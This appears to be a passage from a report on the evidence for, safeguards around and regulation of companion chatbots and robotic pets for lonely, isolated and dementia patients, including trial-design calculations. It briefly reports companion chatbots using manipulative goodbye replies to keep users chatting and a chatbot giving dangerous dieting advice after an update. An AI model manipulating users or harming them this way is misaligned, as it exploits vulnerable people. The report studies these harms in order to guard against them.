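| Recruitment through a marketplace for paid online tasks | De Freitas's 15-minute experiment | The same people, and anyone who doesn't do such work |
| Recruitment of university students | Kai and Sam | Isolated adults outside education |

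A trial can also miss isolated people without excluding them. Murayama and Takase's participants lived alone, but they averaged about 37 contacts a month, including phone calls. People who never go out are less likely to see a recruitment flyer at a community centre. All four men in the analysis had the robot, so the trial gives no controlled evidence about men.

A lack of digital skills is easier to deal with. Staff in Tokyo set up the robot in each home, taught people how to use it and told them whom to contact if it went wrong. A chatbot trial could lend people a tablet and give them the same help. The cost of that help should be included in the product's price, because a council that buys only the software may get worse results than the trial did.

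Consent procedures can exclude the most isolated people with dementia. Inoue's team required a signature from a relative or guardian, and Bevilacqua's team required every patient to have a caregiver. Someone with dementia who has no family and few visitors is an obvious candidate for companion AI, but may have nobody who can sign the form.

Researchers have tested social robots with autistic children and children in hospital, and a scripted chatbot about body image with Brazilian adolescents. But none of the companion chatbot trials described in earlier sections enrolled minors, so they can't show whether a chatbot friend makes a lonely 14-year-old more or less lonely. Results from university students are a poor substitute, because a 14-year-old has less control over whom they see and is still learning how friendships work.

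There is almost as little evidence for housebound people with hardly any contacts, isolated older men, suicidal people who use a chatbot alone, and people with dementia who live by themselves. A seller should not present evidence for another group, even good evidence, as evidence for these.

### Whether exclusion protects people

Ethics committees have good reason to be cautious about enrolling people in crisis. A generative chatbot can say something harmful that nobody predicted, and a suicidal person may be less able to ignore it. Someone desperate for help may also agree to a trial without carefully weighing the risks. It is hard to justify testing a chatbot on people in crisis before it has proved safe with people in less danger.

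Excluding vulnerable people from a trial protects them only if they don't get the product later. Suppose a health service gives a chatbot to 10,000 people on a waiting list, and 5 per cent of them have suicidal thoughts. About 500 people with suicidal thoughts will then be using a product that nobody has tested with people like them. A trial that gave it to 300 people from the same list, without excluding anyone, would have included about 15 people with suicidal thoughts, with staff ready to step in.

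Including 15 people would not show that the chatbot is safe for the other 500. Even if none of the 15 came to serious harm, the true risk could be as high as 20 per cent, by the rule of three. The service would need a trial designed for suicidal patients, which could start with a small group who keep their usual treatment and whose messages a clinician reads promptly. Until then, it makes little sense to exclude these patients from research as too vulnerable and then give them the same chatbot with less supervision.

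Research with minors needs a parent's permission as well as the young person's assent. That can exclude teenagers who confide in a chatbot because they don't want their parents to know about a problem. An ethics committee can sometimes waive parental permission for low-risk research, such as an anonymous survey, but a month of using a companion chatbot is harder to classify as low-risk. Researchers could recruit teenagers who already use one and randomly assign some to take a break or use it less, so the trial doesn't introduce anyone to a new product.

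English law already lets researchers enrol people with dementia who have no relatives. Researchers can ask someone unconnected with the project to advise on whether the person would have wanted to take part, and they must withdraw anyone who shows signs of objecting. Finding such an adviser takes time, and a stranger knows less about the person than a relative would. A care worker who has known the person for years can help by describing how they show pleasure or refusal.

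## Which safeguards to require before and during deployment

Lawmakers have required safeguards for companion AI faster than researchers have tested them. New York's first companion law took effect in November 2025, California's in January 2026 and China's in July 2026. Few trials have compared the same product with and without a particular safeguard, so care homes and health services have to choose safeguards mostly on indirect evidence.

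The table lists nine safeguards in the order a deployer encounters them. Evidence counts as randomised if a trial randomly assigned people to the safeguard itself, and as indirect if it comes from observational studies, comparisons between trials, or trials of something similar. Some safeguards need no proof of benefit because people are entitled to them.

| Safeguard | What supports it |
|---|---|
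| Matching the product to the person | Indirect evidence |
| Consent and disclosure | Ethical argument, plus a randomised trial of disclosure in chats about public policy |
| A human facilitator | Indirect evidence |
| Crisis detection with handover to a person | Ethical argument, plus tests of chatbots' replies |
| Use limits and prompts | Indirect evidence for limits, randomised evidence against manipulative goodbyes |
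| Planned human contact | Randomised evidence for the contact, but not for adding it to a product |
| Outcome monitoring | Ethical argument |
| Retesting after a model change | Indirect evidence, mainly the Tessa case |
| A plan for withdrawal | Ethical argument and users' accounts |

### Matching the product to the person

A deployer should first check whether anyone has tested the product, or something close to it, on people with the same problem. The review by Sohn and colleagues includes a trial of a single-session chatbot with 60 people on waiting lists for eating disorder treatment. A clinic with such a list would learn more from that trial than from a much larger one with healthy students. The review also includes a trial of a special version of Woebot for teenagers with depression and anxiety, but only 17 people took part.

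Chatbots had larger effects on people who already had symptoms, which is indirect evidence for matching. The Kai result for lonely students is somewhat stronger evidence. But both findings are about who benefits, so they don't show who is likely to be harmed.

China's rules give extra protection to minors and elderly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). Two Chinese legal scholars, Dong and Wang (2026), argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that defining vulnerable groups by age is too simple. They would also consider a person's mental state and require risk testing in advance. A happy, socially active 80-year-old probably needs less protection from a chatbot than a suicidal 40-year-old, and considering mental state fits the trials better than using age alone.

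### Consent and disclosure

Consent is required for ethical reasons alone, so it would still be necessary if a trial found that people did just as well without being asked. For someone who lacks the capacity to consent, it means getting a proxy's permission and the person's own assent, which staff check again at each session.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested disclosure in conversations about public policy, with three groups of about 500 people each. One group saw a label saying that the chatbot was an AI, another saw a notice that it was trying to persuade them, and the third saw neither. The AI label added little information, because 98 per cent of the people who saw no notice already knew they were talking to a chatbot. Disclosing the intent to persuade made the chatbot less persuasive.

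Nobody in that trial was looking for companionship, so it supports only a modest conclusion. For most adults, a useful notice would explain something they don't already know, such as who reads their messages or whether the company earns more when they stay longer. The trial also shows that asking users is a poor way to check whether a notice appeared, since about 30 per cent of the people who saw no label later said they had seen one.

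New York requires the less informative kind of notice. The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires an operator to tell every user that "the user is not communicating with a human" at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. The opening notice need not be given more than once a day. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to notify adults only if "a reasonable person" would otherwise take the chatbot for a human.

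California's approach spares most adults a message they don't need. New York's is safer for people with memory problems, but someone who forgets within ten minutes needs a reminder more often than every three hours. A care service can't rely on either law for such a person, so a staff member should explain the product each time.

Another California law, AB 489, bars developers and deployers from implying that a licensed health professional provides the AI's output, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Novel AI Laws Target Companion AI and Mental Health*. Like consent, this rule can be justified without a trial.

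### A human facilitator

Kim and Jeon conclude that care robots are best used with a facilitator, as an addition to human care. This is sensible advice, but their review didn't test it. They recorded whether each trial had a facilitator, but they planned to compare types of robot, groups of people and lengths of treatment. The other evidence, such as the lower dropout in longer chatbot trials with human support, is also indirect.

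To measure the facilitator's effect, researchers would assign some homes to a robot with a facilitator, some to the robot alone, and some to the facilitator alone. The third group matters most to a manager because it could show that the home needs another activities worker rather than a robot.

The strongest reason for having someone in the room is ethical, because a person can notice that a resident is turning away from the seal and end the session. The staff time required depends on how the home runs its sessions. Staying with each of 15 residents for 15 minutes three times a week takes a worker more than 11 hours a week. Three groups of five, meeting for half an hour twice a week as in Norway, take three hours. Neither California's companion laws nor New York's require a facilitator.

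### Crisis detection and handover to a person

California and New York both require a response to users' suicidal thoughts. In California, an operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users without a protocol that includes "a notification to the user that refers the user to crisis service providers". *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), AGORA's copy of the state's first companion law, requires "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation" and a referral to a crisis service.

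An operator can meet either duty by displaying a phone number. A health service should ask for more, because a person in crisis may not call. China's draft rules, published for consultation in December 2025, would have required a human to take over the conversation when a user threatened suicide.

No trial appears to have compared a chatbot that detects crises with one that doesn't, and few ethics committees would approve one. Researchers have instead tested the chatbots' replies. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) evaluated several platforms at different stages of a crisis. Six annotators checked whether the scoring scheme covered the right things, and staff from Singapore's suicide-prevention and mental health services reviewed the work. Such a test can expose a dangerous reply before a patient gets it, but it can't show whether real users reach help. *The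 Rise of AI Companions* (2025) listed distress detection and automatic redirection to human support as designs that researchers still had to develop and test.

Researchers could ethically compare two kinds of handover. Everyone who triggered an alert would see the crisis number, and staff would also phone a randomly selected group of them within the hour. The main outcome would be how many people spoke to someone that day.

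Before promising a handover, a service should work out how many alerts it will get. Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot and 500 of them have suicidal thoughts. A detector that catches 90 per cent of those 500 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else will produce

500 × 0.90 = 450 correct alerts

9,500 × 0.05 = 475 false alerts

Staff would have 925 people to contact, about half of them unnecessarily, and the detector would still miss 50. A service that can't make these contacts at night should say so plainly in the app and show the crisis number to every user.

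From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made. That number is easy to misread, because a chatbot that misses half of all crises will make fewer referrals than one that catches them all. It also doesn't show whether users called the services they were referred to.

### Use limits and prompts

New York requires a notice every three hours, and SB 243 requires a break reminder at the same interval for users known to be minors. Very few people will see either message. Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial used ChatGPT for a total of about two and a half hours over four weeks, so the average participant would never have seen one.

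Trials of break reminders are hard to find. The nearest randomised evidence is the trial in which ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants and became slightly less lonely, but it tested a complete break rather than a limit. Because a hard limit could take away a lonely person's comfort, a phone call from staff when a person's use rises is a better first response.

The case against chatbots that try to stop people leaving is much stronger. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), people chatted with a companion and then said goodbye. They were randomly assigned to receive either a normal reply or one of five manipulative ones, such as suggesting that they were leaving too soon, acting neglected or hinting at something they would miss. Across the experiments, the manipulative replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. A buyer can check for this in an afternoon by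 saying goodbye to the product 20 times and reading the replies.

Warnings may also help, and they are easy to randomise. *AI Watchdog* (2026) tested a second program that monitors a conversation for manipulative patterns. Some participants learned about the patterns beforehand, some got a warning when one appeared, and a control group got neither. The main behavioural measure was whether participants went along with decisions the AI steered them towards. A companion app could use the same design to test prompts such as "Is there someone you could ring tonight?" by counting the calls users made that week.

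A robotic pet needs different rules. In the Japanese trial, three sessions a week with the robotic seal caused no more recorded harm than one, so there is little reason to limit how often residents use it, as long as they can refuse.

### Planned human contact

Planned human contact has the best evidence of the nine safeguards. Phone calls reduced loneliness on one of the two scales used in the Texas trial, and texting a fellow student reduced it in the Canadian trial. But both trials tested human contact without a chatbot. Nobody has shown that combining a chatbot with a weekly call works better than either alone.

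Services should plan human contact because heavy chatbot use may displace other company. The Character.AI survey by Zhang and colleagues raised that possibility without proving it, and its results were similar among the 331 people who had kept using chatbots. A service can easily guard against the risk by counting each client's visits and calls before the product arrives, then finding out why if the number falls. The service should also write into the contract or care plan that the product won't replace any existing visit, since a tight budget can lead to fewer visits even if the client's behaviour doesn't change.

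### Outcome monitoring

A service that gives people an untested or barely tested product has a duty to monitor how they are doing. It could ask about loneliness or symptoms, social contact and distress before they start, at four and twelve weeks, and then every three months. It should also decide in advance what change will prompt a phone call, such as a rise of 5 points on the PHQ-9 depression scale.

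Monitoring protects individuals, but it can't show that the product works, because the group's average might have improved anyway through regression to the mean. For the same reason, an average that stays flat may be a sign of harm.

### Retesting after a model change

The main argument for retesting is the Tessa case, in which a scripted chatbot began giving dangerous dieting advice after the company added generative AI. A new randomised trial for every update isn't practical, but a service can ask for a fixed set of test conversations and have someone compare the replies before and after each change. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) used personas to evaluate companions over several turns. Longer conversations are useful tests because a chatbot may handle one alarming message well and still go along with a false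 belief that builds up over 30 messages. A care service would want personas like its own clients, such as a widow who asks whether the chatbot loves her or a man with dementia who thinks it is his brother.

California will soon require something similar, but only to protect children. *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026), known as Adam's Law, requires a risk assessment before an operator releases a new or substantially modified companion chatbot. It defines a substantial modification as an update that "materially changes its functionality or performance". Buyers of products for adults can use that definition in their contracts and add the right to be notified before such a change and to stay on the old version until they have checked the new one.

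### A plan for withdrawal

People can lose an AI companion when a trial ends, a budget runs out, a company closes or an update changes the companion's personality. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) used interviews, a survey and Reddit posts to study people who had formed relationships with general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. These users had worked out ways to recover a companion after the platform changed. They are unusually attached, so the study can't show how common distress is, but it shows that an update can feel like a loss even when the app still works.

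No trial has compared ways of ending access. A reasonable plan would be to tell the person the end date when they consent, remind them a few weeks beforehand, and schedule a call or visit for the week after access ends. The plan should also state who pays if the person wants to keep the product. For a robot, the seller should state in writing what will still work if the company's servers shut down. China's rules require providers to set safety requirements for launching, upgrading and ending a service, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026).

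### What the laws cover and miss

| Rule | Whom it mainly protects | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | All users, with extra duties for known minors | In force |
| California, Adam's Law | Under-18s | Starts 1 January 2027, most duties from 1 July |
| New York, Article 47 | All users | In force |
| New York, Article 48 | Under-18s | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| China, interim measures on humanlike AI | All users, with extra protection for minors and elderly people | In force |
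| European Union, AI Act, Article 5 | People vulnerable through age, disability or social or economic situation | In force |
| United States, medical device law | Patients using products intended for treatment | Depends on the product's intended use |

Robotic pets mostly fall outside the companion laws. The definition in California's SB 243 requires "a natural language interface", which a robotic seal lacks. China's rules cover services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction (*人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, 2026). SB 243 also exempts some stand-alone voice assistants, but not ones that sustain a relationship or are likely to stir the user's emotions. An Alexa speaker that only plays the radio is probably exempt, while one that a home sets up as a companion may not be.

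Care providers should also check whether they count as operators themselves. California's definition covers anyone who "makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in the state", and New York's covers anyone who provides an AI companion. A care home that signs residents up for a chatbot could arguably fit either definition, so it should agree with the seller on who is responsible for each duty.

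The strictest new duties protect minors, but no trials have tested companion chatbots on them. New York's governor signed the state's second law on 28 October, as Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The bill, *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026), prohibits flattery, unprompted questions about feelings and encouragement of secrecy. It also bars a chatbot from using personal matters that a minor mentioned more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.

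Some of these bans need little evidence, since nobody has a good reason to let a chatbot tell a child to keep secrets from adults. The ban on memory is harder to judge. It may limit attachment, but a chatbot without memory can't follow up on yesterday's conversation about bullying. In adults, chatbots relieved loneliness for a few minutes because of their caring manner, so New York is removing features with a small proven benefit for adults to prevent an unmeasured harm to teenagers. That can still be the right choice, because legislators don't have to wait for children to be harmed. A state could learn a good deal by funding a trial, with consenting families, that compares chatbots with and without these features.

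Adam's Law limits children by default to one hour per session and two hours a day, which is far tighter than a reminder every three hours but just as untested. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that the law repeals SB 243's specific duties towards minors and that most of the replacements start on 1 July 2027. The repeal appears to take effect on 1 January 2027, so California may not require break reminders for minors in the first half of that year.

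American laws don't yet reflect the evidence on isolated adults. An 85-year-old in New York gets a notice and a crisis number, but the law doesn't require anyone to check whether she is seeing fewer people.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could demand more, but only for some products. A chatbot is a medical device if its maker intends it to treat depression, but usually not if it is sold for company or general wellbeing, even if many of its users are depressed. When the FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, the agency had not authorised any. Sellers should therefore be able to show a chatbot's FDA status if they claim it treats depression, and shouldn't quote symptom scores in their marketing if they deny making that claim.

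The EU AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities "due to their age, disability or a specific social or economic situation" if they also distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Dementia could count as a disability, but the Act doesn't list loneliness alone. Experiments on manipulative replies to users' goodbyes can show that a tactic changes behaviour, but significant harm is much harder to establish. The ban therefore probably works better against flagrant abuse than as a standard for ordinary products.

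### A pilot for a group of care homes

Suppose a group of care homes wants to know whether robotic seals calm residents with dementia better than an ordinary activity does. The comparison homes would get a soft toy or a singalong, with the same staff for the same length of time. This is a harder test than comparing the seals with usual care, but it matches the choice the manager faces.

The group should first decide on the smallest difference that would justify the price, which here is 0.3 standard deviations. If individual residents could be assigned separately, the number needed in each group would be

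2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 175

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. But homes must be assigned whole. With 15 residents per home and an intracluster correlation of 0.05, the calculation continues:

1 + (15 − 1) × 0.05 = 1.7

175 × 1.7 ≈ 298 residents

298 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 372 residents, to allow for 20 per cent dropout

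372 ÷ 15 ≈ 25 homes

That is 25 homes in each group, or 50 homes and 750 residents altogether. The Queensland trial, the largest so far, had 28 homes. A third group with usual care would bring the total to 75 homes.

The answer depends heavily on the intracluster correlation, which nobody knows in advance.

| Intracluster correlation | Residents per group, with dropout | Homes per group |
|---|---|---|
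| 0.02 | 280 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 372 | 25 |
| 0.068, as for agitation in Queensland | 427 | 29 |
| 0.10 | 525 | 35 |

Recruiting more residents in each home helps less than one might expect. With 30 residents per home instead of 15, and a within-home correlation of 0.05, each trial arm still needs 18 homes. Adjusting for starting scores can help much more. If residents' first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7, the adjustment roughly halves the sample, to about 13 homes per arm with 15 residents each. A careful planner would add one or two homes because calculations with so few are less reliable. Agitation scores may well be less stable than this correlation assumes, so the group should check its own records before relying on the smaller sample.

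The trial could run as follows:

- **Enrolment.** Managers obtain consent or proxy permission before anyone knows which homes will get the seal. A statistician outside the company then assigns the homes by chance.
- **Main outcome.** A rater who doesn't know the home's group scores agitation at the start and after 12 weeks, at times when no seal or toy is in the room. This tests whether residents are calmer in general.
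- **Other outcomes.** Staff record doses of sedatives, falls, time with visitors and other residents, refusals, and distress when a session ends. The team measures agitation again at six months.
- **Analysis.** The team uses an intention-to-treat analysis that allows for the clustering.

Researchers should set the stopping rules before the first session. If a resident refuses or becomes distressed at two sessions in a row, the sessions stop for that person, but the measurements continue if the person and the proxy agree. An independent doctor reviews every serious event, and the sessions pause in all the homes if the seal might have caused one, for instance by spreading an infection or tripping someone. Halfway through, someone outside the team compares harms in the two groups. If the seal seems to be working, the trial should stop early only when the evidence is overwhelming, because early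 results often exaggerate the benefit.

### What a smaller operator can do

A company with ten homes can't run this trial. With five homes in each group, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, far larger than a robotic seal is likely to produce. Its pilot would probably find no effect, or find one by chance that later trials wouldn't replicate.

It could let each resident try both products. Chance decides who has the seal for the first month and who has the soft toy, and then they swap. Because residents are compared with themselves, far fewer are needed. If scores in the two months have a correlation of 0.7, the number is

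(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × (1 − 0.7) ÷ 0.3² ≈ 52

or about 65 with 20 per cent dropout. This works best if residents have sessions individually, since a seal in a shared lounge reaches everybody. It also assumes that the benefit ends when the seal goes. The Queensland results suggest that it does, but the Norwegian ones raise some doubt, so a gap of a week or two between the products would be wise. The swap can't reveal effects that take months to appear.

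Operators can also run the full trial together. It needs 50 homes, so five companies with ten each would be enough, provided they agree on the same questionnaire, sessions and comparison before anyone starts.

A single home with 15 residents can find out which of them enjoy the seal, but not whether it works in general. It can try a soft toy first, then borrow or rent a seal and note whether each resident reaches for it, ignores it or pushes it away. After eight weeks, it could keep the seal for the residents who clearly enjoy it, or send it back if none do.
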